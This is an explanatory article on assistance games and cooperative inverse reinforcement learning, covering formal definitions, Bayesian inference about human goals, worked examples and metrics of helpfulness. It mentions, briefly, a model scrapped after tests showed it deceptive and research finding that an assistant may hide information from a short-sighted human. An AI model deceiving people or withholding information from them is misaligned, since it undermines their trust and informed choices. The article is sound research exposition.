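# Formal definitions of helpfulness in assistance games and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

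## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping someone without knowing at the start what they want. Its two players, a human and an assistant, earn the same reward, which depends on the human's wishes. Only the human knows these wishes. Researchers in artificial intelligence use the model to define helpfulness exactly, as the extent to which the assistant's behaviour raises the shared reward. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with a person's.

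*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to help a human build a house on an empty plot in Minecraft, the block-building video game. Only the human can see the plan of the house. When the human marks out a foundation, the assistant digs it out. When the assistant builds the walls too tall, the human breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and breaks the other surplus blocks. Digging a foundation requires very little knowledge of the plan, but adding the final decorations requires a lot, so the assistant has to keep judging whether it knows enough to act.

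The more familiar way to build a goal-directed machine is to give it the goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the 2016 paper, calls this the "standard model" and thinks it will fail for powerful systems. He repeated the argument in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* (October 2026), an interview that followed OpenAI's decision to scrap a model because tests had shown it to be deceptive. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Russell thinks it is impossible to build a machine that knows exactly what people want. A fixed objective is fine for a laboratory robot that can only roll to the lift and greet visitors, since its designers can foresee most of what it might do. Designers of a more capable machine are in the position of King Midas,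 who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and family.

Russell's alternative, from his book *Human Compatible*, is a machine whose only objective is to realise human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about those preferences and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them (Quanta Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, 2020). An assistance game is a mathematical version of this proposal.

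### The parts of the game

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In the Minecraft game, the state is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block (air counts as a kind), together with where the players are and what they carry. An *action* is something a player can do in that state, such as placing a block or standing still. Each step brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good the step was. In the Minecraft game, a correct block earns +1 and a mistake earns −1. The plan determines what counts as correct, so it serves as the *reward parameter*, written θ. Any information that specifies what the human wants can serve as θ. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a programming task, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass.

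A *policy* is a rule for choosing a player's action based on what it has seen. Actions can affect later rewards, so the model includes a *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, to compare rewards now with rewards later. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the same reward now; with γ at 1, it counts in full.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues collect these parts in a tuple, an ordered list that specifies one particular game:

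M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The superscript H stands for the human and the superscript R for "robot", meaning the assistant. When R is not a superscript, it is the reward function.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the house-building game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states | every arrangement of blocks, players and inventories |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | the actions open to the human and to the assistant | moving, placing, breaking, doing nothing |
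| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how the grid changes after both players move |
| Θ | the possible values of θ | around 10⁴⁰⁰ building plans |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the shared reward | +1 or −1 for each block, depending on the plan |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | the prior: how likely each starting state and each θ is before play begins | a random draw from a collection of houses |
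| γ | the discount factor | how much less a later block counts |

The assistant can infer a lot about the plan from a few blocks because its prior favors houses with walls and roofs. If every plan were equally likely, including blocks scattered at random, the first hundred correct blocks would give no information about the next one.

### One round of play

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know P₀. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They then receive the same reward and see each other's actions, and T produces the next state. θ stays the same throughout the game.

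The human's policy, πᴴ, can therefore depend on θ and on the whole history of states and actions, while the assistant's policy, πᴿ, can depend only on the history. This history does not include rewards. Rewards count towards both players' scores, but the assistant's policy does not take them as input. If it did, the assistant could often infer θ from the rewards without paying much attention to the human.

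Later work varies these details. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the assistant see the reward. The players repeat the game over many rounds, and the preference may change between rounds. The assistant still never sees the preference itself, so it cannot tell what another action would have earned. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the 2016 tuple but let the human move first, so that the assistant can respond within the same step.

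The score of a pair of policies is its *expected return*:

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The sum adds up the discounted rewards of one game, and E averages that total over everything left to chance, including the draw of θ. An assistant that served one kind of house very well and all the others very badly could therefore easily score worse than one that was passable at every kind. J depends on both players' policies, so it can score an assistant only when paired with a particular human policy. One can fix the human's policy and find the assistant policy that maximizes J, called the best response, or find the pair of policies with the highest J, called the optimal joint policy.

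J has no term for teaching or learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a key property of the model, because the shared reward already motivates both. Breaking one surplus block, for example, takes the human one move and saves several.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

While it plays, the assistant holds a *belief*, a probability for each possible value of θ. The belief starts at the prior and changes with every human action, according to Bayes' rule:

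new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × probability that a human who wants θ would act this way

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; the assistant rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, two blocks are stacked and the human wants to complete one of two Tetris shapes. If the shape is an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, and both moves are equally good. If it is the other shape, the block has to go at the side. The human puts it at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would always do this, while someone who wanted an L and chose at random between the two moves would do it half the time. If the assistant initially considered the shapes equally likely, the probability of the other shape rises to (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½), which is ⅔. If it initially gave that shape a one-in-four chance, the same move would raise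 the probability to 0.4, and the assistant would still consider the L more likely.

The figure of one half came from an assumption about people. Suppose instead that anyone who wants an L always starts with the top block. If the person started with a block at the side, the assistant could then rule out an L, whatever its prior (unless it was already certain that the person wanted one). The same move leads the assistant to different beliefs in the two cases because its model of the human is different.

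### Wanting coffee and fetching coffee

CIRL takes its name from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns high reward. IRL instead starts with observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function behind it. This suggests a simple design for a helpful machine, which would watch people, infer what they find rewarding and then pursue that.

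Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the recipe. The first is that the machine adopts the reward function it infers. If it inferred from a person's morning behaviour that they want coffee, it would then want coffee itself, which wouldn't help them. In an assistance game, the assistant's objective is always to earn reward for the human, and θ specifies what earns that reward. As the assistant's belief shifts towards "this person wants coffee", its best action shifts towards bringing them a cup. An assistant with the same objective would learn to bring tea to a tea drinker.

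The other flaw of standard IRL is that it assumes people act efficiently while the machine watches. Making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach somebody to make coffee. A sensible teacher would point out where the spare supplies are and what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The learner would ask about the button with the steam symbol and try making a cup, even if the first attempts were undrinkable. Standard IRL excludes these actions, but the game includes them, and the players should take them whenever they raise J.

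The recipe also separates inferring the goal from pursuing it. Once the machine starts the second step, it treats its estimate as the goal, as in the standard model but with a guess in place of an instruction. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on a later variant of CIRL, describes the aim as a policy that assists the human, rather than a learned reward with a separate policy to optimise it. Such a policy never has to commit to an estimate. It can choose actions that do well on average across its belief about the human's goal, which may mean waiting or asking a question.

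Laidlaw and colleagues draw a similar contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is standard in training chatbots and teaches a model to produce responses that human raters prefer. Raters can be fooled, and rating replies one at a time gives the model little reason to ask what the user meant. In an assistance game, the score depends on the true θ, regardless of what anyone thinks of the assistant's conduct. This advantage is easiest to secure in simulation, where the designer draws θ and can check the assistant against it. No such check is available with a live user. In practice, RLHF won out over assistance games, which, according to the retrospective, were too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings.

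### Decisions with part of the picture missing

The standard model of a single decision-maker acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). The decision-maker sees the state, acts and collects a reward, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, and the decision-maker gets only clues about it. For example, a parent deciding whether to feed a crying baby can't see its hunger, and the crying is imperfect evidence of it. Solving a POMDP means finding a policy that maps beliefs about the hidden part to actions. The best policy sometimes takes an action only to improve those beliefs. Exact solutions are usually infeasible to compute because there are infinitely many possible beliefs to plan for.

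CIRL can be reduced to a POMDP in which θ is hidden and the human's actions are evidence about it. This reduction is useful because CIRL has two decision-makers, and problems in which several players each hold private information are far harder than POMDPs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the reduction by introducing an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for each possible θ. The human, who knows θ, applies the rule. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of a world state and a θ. The assistant therefore doesn't need to remember the history, because some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state, the assistant's belief about θ and, for the human, θ itself.

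This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general case, but still very hard. At every step, the coordinator has to choose among rules, and with five human actions and ten values of θ there are already 5¹⁰ of them, nearly ten million. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still call the general problem intractable for an assistant that has to plan as it goes.

### The human as environment or as player

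Treating help as a POMDP is older than CIRL. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan et al., 2014) defined the *hidden-goal MDP*. At the start of an episode, the human picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The assistant sees the world and everything the human does in it, but not the goal. The two take turns, the assistant may pass, and the model measures all rewards from the human's perspective. One can think of the hidden-goal MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs with the same states, one per goal, where the assistant has to work out which one it is in.

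Most of this reappears in the 2016 CIRL tuple, with Θ in place of the set of goals. The hidden-goal tuple has one entry that CIRL lacks, the human's policy π. Fern and colleagues take this policy as given. It is a fixed rule that maps the current state and the goal to probabilities over actions, and they stress that it "need not be optimal in any sense". From the assistant's side, the human is a part of the environment that carries information about the goal.

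Fern and colleagues prove that even this one-sided problem is hard. Deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, as hard as the same question for POMDPs in general. This holds even when the world is deterministic, because the human can still act randomly. They concede that the cases in their proof are pathological, since the human's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. For more cooperative humans, they prove that simple rules let the assistant do nearly as well as one that knows the goal.

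Taking the human's policy π as given is useful in practice because a designer can include any habit, slip or bad strategy in π, and what the assistant should do is still well defined. However, someone has to supply π or the assistant has to learn it, and the model does not explain why people behave as they do. For example, the person who points out the spare coffee does so because the machine is watching. A designer could write that habit into π by hand, but the model would not explain it or predict that it would stop once the machine knew where the coffee was.

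In CIRL, the human is also a player and chooses a policy to maximize the same J as the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the key difference from the hidden-goal model and consider it crucial to representing the human's incentive to teach. The theory must therefore specify what the human will do as well as what the assistant should do, and its optimal solution assumes that the two agreed on a plan before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming both the human and the assistant in this way is infeasible in reality.

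Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games to both models. To train their Minecraft assistant, they fixed a model of a human builder and searched for the assistant policy that received the most reward when paired with it. This is the problem Fern and colleagues posed in 2014, except that the order of turns differs and the possible goals are 10⁴⁰⁰ house plans instead of a list of folders.

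## Which policy does an assistance game call helpful?

An assistant's policy may get high reward with one person and very little with another, so whether it counts as helpful depends on the human policy it is paired with. The two standard choices are to hold the human policy fixed, which gives the best response, or to optimize it together with the assistant's policy, which gives the optimal joint policy.

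For a best response, the human's policy πᴴ is fixed:

πᴿ ∈ argmax over π of J(πᴴ, π)

Here argmax picks out the policy, or policies, with the highest J. For an optimal joint policy, both policies are free, and the assistant's half of the best pair counts as helpful:

(πᴴ⋆, πᴿ⋆) ∈ argmax over π and π′ of J(π, π′)

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines both optimal policy pairs and best responses. It notes that every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could raise J by changing policy alone. The assistant's half of the pair, πᴿ⋆, is therefore a best response to a human who plays the other half, though not necessarily to other humans. This overlap makes the two definitions easy to confuse.

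A best response requires a correct model of the person. If πᴴ is not how this person behaves, the assistant's policy is optimal for a different human policy. An optimal joint policy prescribes what the human does, so it requires no data about how people behave. However, the human and the assistant must settle on the same pair of policies before the human sees θ, and the human must then follow their part of it.

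Which assistant policy counts as helpful can depend on how the human acts. Emmons and colleagues study games in which each player may see only part of the world. If the human always picks the action with the highest immediate reward, the best-responding assistant may have to hide information from them, because the choice they make without it reveals what they want. If the human plays optimally, the assistant no longer has this reason to hide information.

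### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-move game. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what the human made, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The total reward is the value of everything the two of them made, with no discounting.

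Suppose first that the assistant ignores the human. It makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50 whatever θ is, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average, given that the average value of θ is ½. The human can't teach this assistant anything, so they make two of whichever item they prefer, which is worth 1.5 on average. The total expected return is 51.5.

Now the assistant watches the human, who still acts as if alone, making two paperclips when θ is above ½ and two staples when it is below. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this human an expert demonstrator. If the human makes two paperclips, the assistant can conclude that θ lies between ½ and 1, with every value in that range still equally likely. The mean is now ¾, so 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 on average, compared with the 50 it would get from making some of each. The same reasoning applies to staples, so adding the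 human's 1.5 gives an expected return of 69. This assistant follows the usual IRL method, and its policy is a best response to an expert demonstrator.

The assistant's calculation used only the mean of θ. Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper shows that this is enough once the human has finished demonstrating and the assistant acts alone. The assistant's best policy is then the one that would be best if θ equaled its mean under the assistant's belief. This is because 90 paperclips earn 90θ, and the average of 90θ is 90 times the average of θ. An assistant certain that θ is ¾ would make the same 90 paperclips as one that knows only that θ is above ½.

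The shortcut works because the reward is linear in θ. When it isn't, the assistant has to average the rewards instead of averaging θ. In the Minecraft game, for example, two house plans have no average, but a block that is right with probability 0.6 has an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

It also matters that the assistant will learn nothing more. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) covers a case in which the assistant cannot learn about the reward function until a certain time, when the human reveals all of it. Until then, the best policy trades expected reward against the ability to pursue whichever reward function the human reveals. An assistant that considered only the mean might use up something it would need later.

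### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the assistant follows with 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. The human could instead have made one of each, for a reward of 1. An expert does that only when θ is exactly ½, so the assistant would have taken θ to be ½ and made 50 of each. The total would then have been 51, because the human would have lost 0.02 on the first move and gained 4.1 on the second.

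*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), works through the example and describes the human as effectively choosing among three bundles: 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips. The middle bundle is worth 51 whatever θ is. The paperclips are worth 92θ, which is more than 51 only when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). The staples are worth more than 51 only when θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). Between these values, the human should make one of each.

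This proves Theorem 3: in some games, the human's best response to an IRL assistant is to stop behaving like the expert that the assistant expects. In these games, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to π.

The assistant does not need to change its replies when the human switches. One of each now means that θ is somewhere between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean is still ½, and 50 of each is still the best reply. Two paperclips now put the mean at about 0.78, which makes paperclips an even better choice than before. The two policies are best responses to each other, and together they form the optimal joint policy. Its expected return is

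J = (10/92) × 51 + 2 × ∫ 92θ dθ ≈ 5.54 + 63.73 = 69.27

where the integral runs from 51/92 to 1 and the factor of 2 covers the matching cases with staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention a human who makes one of each whenever θ falls in the middle third of its range. A best response to this human earns about 68.1, less than a best response to the expert earns.

| Human makes one of each when … | Assistant | Expected return |
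|---|---|---|
| θ = ½ exactly (expert) | ignores the human | 51.5 |
| θ is between ⅓ and ⅔ | best response | 68.1 |
| θ = ½ exactly (expert) | best response | 69 |
| θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 | best response | 69.27 |

The assistant gives the same replies in the last three rows, so the whole difference in reward comes from the human. Taking the human's behaviour into account at all adds 17.5 to the reward, while better teaching adds only 0.27 more. That extra reward goes to the roughly one human in nine whose θ falls in the middle band, and they gain 2.5 each on average. Theorem 3 establishes that teaching can beat expert behaviour, but not how much this matters in other games.

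Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless draw a practical conclusion. Designers of systems that learn from demonstrations should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert behaviour, because violating it gets them better results. (Later work calls a human who acts partly to inform the assistant *pedagogic*, and an assistant that interprets actions in this light *pragmatic*.)

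### The 2016 simulation

To see whether teaching mattered in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a grid. For the first half of the time, the human steered it from the middle of the map while the assistant watched. The assistant then steered alone from a random starting point. The reward at each location was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each a smooth bump around a point that both players knew. The weights, between −1 and 1, made up θ. The assistant used maximum-entropy IRL, which treats the human as a noisy expert.

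The researchers drew 500 random values of θ and tested each with two simulated humans. One was the expert, who collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. In the example that they illustrate, this meant going straight to the best spot and staying there, so the assistant learned where that spot was and little else. The other human chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

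where φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path takes in, and φ(θ) is what the assistant would expect to see on average from someone who wants θ. The first term is the reward along the path. The second is a penalty for giving the assistant a misleading impression, and η sets its weight. In the same example, this human visited both areas of high reward, and the assistant learned about both.

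The main measure was the reward the assistant lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of its true value. With 3 features, the average loss was 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after an instructive one. With 10 features, the losses were 16.1 and 4.3, according to Hadfield-Menell's dissertation. Teaching made a very large difference here, unlike in the office example.

In the 10-feature results, instructive demonstrations removed almost three quarters of the loss, even though they brought the estimated reward function only slightly closer to the true one (a distance of 13.3 instead of 15.3). Presumably, many errors in the estimate of θ have no effect on where the robot should go.

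A follow-up varied how competent the assistant expected the human to be. Losses were lowest when it expected an intermediate level of competence. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, the human can't show it which value of θ is right when many values have the same perfect path.

The instructive "human" in the simulation was a program that had the exact θ and could compute how the assistant would interpret its path, and the researchers tuned η before the game began. The simulation is good evidence that a human can benefit from teaching an IRL assistant, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether real users would work out how to teach one.

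### Computing the two kinds of policy

In the office game, one can check every pair of policies. Larger games need a more efficient method, and for both definitions the usual first step is to turn the game into a POMDP, a model of a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state. The two definitions lead to different POMDPs.

For a fixed human, Laidlaw and colleagues credit the reduction to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and call the result an *assistance POMDP*. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the only actions are the assistant's. At each step, the environment draws the human's action from πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), much as it might draw the weather, and then produces the next state. The assistant observes that state and the human's action. Since πᴴ is now part of the rules by which the world changes, only one decision-maker is left. (If the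 human's behaviour also depends on earlier events, the hidden state has to include them.)

Any POMDP algorithm can then search for the best response, but it isn't guaranteed to find it. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, on the Minecraft assistance game. The clearest signal early in training was that placing and breaking blocks tends to be a mistake, and the assistant ended up building almost nothing.

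An optimal joint policy requires a different construction, because the human's policy is now one of the unknowns and can't be part of the environment. This construction uses the imaginary coordinator, an idea from control theory that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis developed for teams of controllers with partly shared information in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). According to Theorem 1 of the CIRL paper, for any pair of human and robot policies in an assistance game, there is a coordinator policy with the same return.

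The proof shows that a coordinator can imitate any pair of policies, and that the two players can imitate any coordinator policy. The coordinator has seen everything the assistant has seen, so it can work out the assistant's next action and prescribe it. It doesn't know θ, but it can give the human the rule "for each θ, do what πᴴ would do after this history". In the other direction, the assistant has all of the coordinator's information, so it can calculate its own instruction from the coordinator's policy. The human can do the same and then look up the action for their own θ. The players don't need to send messages during the game, but they must both use the same coordinator policy, which is why they need the prior agreement.

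The coordinator has many options even in a small game. In a cooking game from the dissertation, two players prepare one of two recipes from three ingredients, and each can also do nothing. The assistance POMDP has four actions, while the coordinator has 64 combinations to choose from, because it pairs one of 4² = 16 possible rules for the human with one of four actions for the assistant.

Much of this is avoidable. POMDP algorithms commonly work backwards from the end of the game and calculate what each of the assistant's plans would earn for each θ. The human knows θ and can choose the best action directly from those numbers, so the algorithm can fill in that action without listing the rules. In a version with two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from 394.5 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the ordinary method ran out of memory, and the modified one took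 0.16 seconds.

All this assumes that θ is the only private information. If each player can also see things that the other can't, they generally need beliefs about each other's beliefs, and finding an optimal pair of policies is NEXP-hard, as Emmons and colleagues note. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time.

### Why the belief is enough

In both POMDPs, the assistant can forget the history of the game as long as it keeps its belief about θ. To see why, take the current state s and any plan σ for the rest of the game, including how to respond to whatever the human does next. Let α(s; θ) be the reward that this plan would earn on average if the human wanted θ. The assistant doesn't know θ, so the plan is worth

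Σ b(θ) α(s; θ)

to it, where b(θ) is the probability that the assistant gives to θ and the sum runs over all values of θ. The past enters this formula only through s and b. If two different histories lead to the same state and the same belief, every plan has the same value after both, and the same plan is best.

The assistant usually needs the whole belief, not just its mean. Suppose one office assistant is certain that θ is ½, while another thinks θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Both beliefs have a mean of ½, so if the assistants have to act now, both should make 50 of each. If they could first ask the human a question, the answer wouldn't help the first assistant, but it would raise the second one's expected reward from 50 to 90.

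In an optimal pair, both the assistant's policy and the human's depend on the assistant's belief. This is convenient for the assistant, which can access its belief directly, but more demanding for the human, who has to keep track of what the assistant has concluded so far. The belief is also correct only if the assistant has applied Bayes' rule to the policy the human is actually using.

### When several pairs are best

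An assistance game can have more than one optimal joint policy, which makes it harder to agree on one. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives a simple example. A human demonstrates how to cross some terrain to a target. Half of all humans like lava and the other half dislike it equally strongly, but they are otherwise identical, and the demonstration terrain has no lava. Afterwards, the assistant has to choose between a world with lava and one without.

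Suppose there are two equally good routes to the target, and the human picks one at random. The assistant learns nothing about whether the human likes lava and has to guess. Their policies are best responses to each other, because the assistant can't learn anything from a random choice and the human can't influence a guess that ignores the route. But they could do better together. If people who like lava always take the left route and people who dislike it take the right one, the demonstration is just as good and the assistant chooses correctly every time. So a pair of mutual best responses can fall short of the optimum, as the dissertation proves.

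The office game has the same weakness. An expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly ½, which has probability zero, so J doesn't depend on how the assistant would reply to that choice. An assistant that would reply with 90 staples is as much a best response to the expert as one that would make 50 of each. But with the first assistant, the human has no reason to make one of each, and the pair's expected reward stays at 69. Theorem 3 depends on the assistant choosing the more sensible reply to an event it assigns probability zero.

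In the lava example, the players could instead have agreed that the right route means liking lava. This pair of policies has exactly the same J, and nothing in the description of the game favours either convention. If the human follows one and the assistant the other, each is playing their half of an optimal joint policy, yet the assistant is wrong every time, which is worse than tossing a coin. This is a serious problem for calling πᴿ⋆ helpful without qualification, since it may be the worst possible policy for a human who has learned the other convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized in 2016 that finding an optimal pair is not the same as solving the game, and left the coordination problem for later.

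One response is to look for the pairs that people are likely to play. Emmons and colleagues suggest that optimal pairs are more plausible when they require simpler behaviour from the human. Someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer will probably assume that this is the temperature, not a coded message from the assistant. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's approach, if both players can independently reason their way to the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, the human's first action reveals the goal without prior discussion.

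The human and the assistant might also reach an optimal pair of policies by practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* separates two difficulties. First, the number of possible pairs is exponential, so even an idealized "meta-player" who chose both policies would have trouble finding the best pair. Second, there is no such meta-player, so the human and the assistant must each learn separately over many rounds and still end up with policies that work well together.

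## How much better off is the human than without the assistant?

An assistant's expected return J doesn't measure how much the assistant helped. In the office game, the best response to an expert earns 69, but 1.5 of that comes from the two items the human makes, which the human would have had anyway. In another game, the human might produce nearly all of the return, and J would be high even if the assistant did nothing. J also has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every score would make every assistant look excellent without changing their ranking.

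Measuring help therefore requires a second number, the return the human would have had otherwise:

gain = J(πᴴ, πᴿ) − J(baseline)

With the human alone as the baseline, the gain in the office game is 69 − 1.5 = 67.5. The baseline doesn't depend on the assistant's policy, so for a given human, the policy with the highest J also has the highest gain. Subtracting the baseline means that a gain of zero is no better or worse than having no assistant. If the gain is negative, the human would do better to switch the assistant off.

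This improvement is hard to measure because the baseline is a counterfactual. Nobody can watch the same person do the same task both with and without help, so someone has to estimate one of the two outcomes.

### Counting the steps saved

Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define help in terms of cost, so a lower number is better and the subtraction runs the other way:

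H = cost(human alone) − cost(human and assistant together)

In one example, a person needs nine steps to make a blueberry pie. A robot assistant can work in parallel, for instance by preheating the oven while the person fetches the butter, and together they need six steps. The assistant's *helpfulness*, H, is 3.

*Relative helpfulness* divides H by the cost of working alone, which gives 3/9, or 33.3 per cent. *Normalized helpfulness* divides H by the most that any joint plan could have saved. If six steps is the minimum, this assistant scores 1, and one with which the pie took seven steps would score ⅔. The relative version is useful to someone deciding whether to start a job. Someone loading a roomful of furniture onto a truck wants to know that the help will be substantial compared with the work, whereas help is just a bonus when moving one large piece across a room.

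An assistant often doesn't know the goal. If the person takes blueberries out of the refrigerator, they may be making a pie or a smoothie. *Expected helpfulness* averages the relative version over the possible team plans, weighting each by its probability given what the assistant has seen so far:

E[H_R | observations] = Σ H_R(plan) × Pr(plan | observations)

Freedman and colleagues computed these measures in Foodworld, a simulated kitchen where a dish is a stack of items in the right order. Each player can hold one item at a time. The costs below are for optimal plans.

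| Dish | Kitchen | Steps alone | Steps together | H | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueberry pie | organized | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Blueberry pie | cluttered | 16 | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Jelly doughnut | organized | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Jelly doughnut | cluttered | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0.43 |

The assistant has the same abilities in all four rows, but it is more helpful in a messy kitchen, where there is more to clear. H therefore depends on both the assistant and the situation, so comparing two assistants requires giving them the same tasks. Normalized helpfulness is 1 in every row because no plan could have saved more.

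In another run, the assistant had to infer the dish. It stood idle for two steps, recognized the pie, and then helped finish it in four more. The total was again six, so waiting to find out what the person wanted did not add any steps.

H can also be negative. A clumsy robot that keeps dropping the flour makes the job longer than it would have been without the robot. H can even be infinite, because planning researchers assign infinite cost to a goal that no plan can reach. A robot that cuts the oven's power cord has a helpfulness of −∞. If a person always burns the pie and the robot never does, the robot's helpfulness is +∞. One possible plan with an H of −∞, however improbable, makes the expected value of H −∞, and relative helpfulness is undefined when the person's cost of acting alone is infinite. An assistance game with finite rewards avoids these problems, but its designer has to choose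 a finite penalty for a ruined pie.

Large negative values turn up in less contrived settings too. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, simulated household robots that fetch and put away objects without being asked. They define the value of the robot's presence as the change in what gets achieved minus the change in effort, compared with the person acting alone. This definition also gives credit for goals that a person reaches only because the robot freed some of their time, which H leaves out. (In the simulation, the person's goals stayed fixed, so this term was close to zero.)

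Patel and Chernova's main measure was net actions saved, which is the number of actions the person could skip minus the extra ones needed to undo the robot's mistakes, as a percentage of the actions the person would have taken alone. When the simulated person followed a script, all the robots saved work. Patel and Chernova then let a language model decide whether the person would accept, undo or redirect what the robot had done. Their own robot still saved 17.7 per cent, but one that ran on a plain language model went from saving 19.5 per cent to −174.5 per cent, or about 175 extra actions for every 100 the person would have taken alone. Because a language model simulated the person's reactions, the exact figures may not carry over to real households. Still, the same robot can appear to save work or add to it depending on whether the evaluation lets people react to what it does.

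### Whose effort counts?

H depends on what the cost includes. Freedman and colleagues usually count steps or time for the whole team. If only the human's effort counts, as when a delivery company measures how many miles its driver has to drive, an assistant that can do the job alone gets the highest score by doing everything. Freedman and colleagues worry that this would turn the robot into a "lackey" and encourage the human to be lazy.

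One remedy they consider is to penalize the human for doing nothing. If the penalty for each step is the same for waiting as for working, the best plan is usually the one that finishes soonest, with the human and the assistant both busy. They admit that penalizing waiting is questionable in some settings, since an idle person uses time but hardly any energy.

Whether doing everything is a fault depends on the person. Someone who wants a pie may be happy to find it already baked, while someone who enjoys baking misses out on that pleasure. A count of steps can't distinguish the two. In an assistance game, θ should capture this difference, and if the reward function included the pleasure of baking, the lackey would be unhelpful to the second person. Freedman and colleagues take a step in this direction by suggesting that costs be scaled to a person's tastes, so that a driver who dislikes residential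 streets has a higher cost for driving there than for doing nothing.

*Offloading Score* (2026) estimates how many steps an average user would have needed without an AI tool and calculates the fraction that the tool saved. This fraction has the same form as relative helpfulness, but the paper uses it to measure reliance. On its own, a score near 1 could mean either that the tool gave excellent help or that the person has stopped doing the work.

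### Helping early or helping safely

An assistant that waits until it is certain will often be too late to help. Freedman and colleagues studied this trade-off between certainty and speed with RIKER, a program that controls a robot while keeping the probability of failure below a chosen limit Δ. The human was making oatmeal, cereal or waffles, each equally likely. The robot could start at once or wait briefly to see what the human did. The researchers ran 50 simulations at each value of Δ, 2,100 in total.

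Expected helpfulness was higher when RIKER could take more risks, and it dropped as the risk limit tightened past about 0.5. A very cautious robot often does nothing, so the human is little better off than they would be alone. But the robot also failed more often when it could take more risks, for example by guessing the wrong breakfast and starting to make it.

The scoring favours boldness, though, because each simulation stopped at a failure and the researchers calculated helpfulness only up to that point. They note that continuing the run could have lowered the score, since someone would have had to deal with the wrong breakfast. The simulations therefore show that caution makes the assistant somewhat less helpful, but they don't show how much risk is worth taking. Researchers can use J to work that out once the reward function includes a penalty for failure.

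### The value of one act of help

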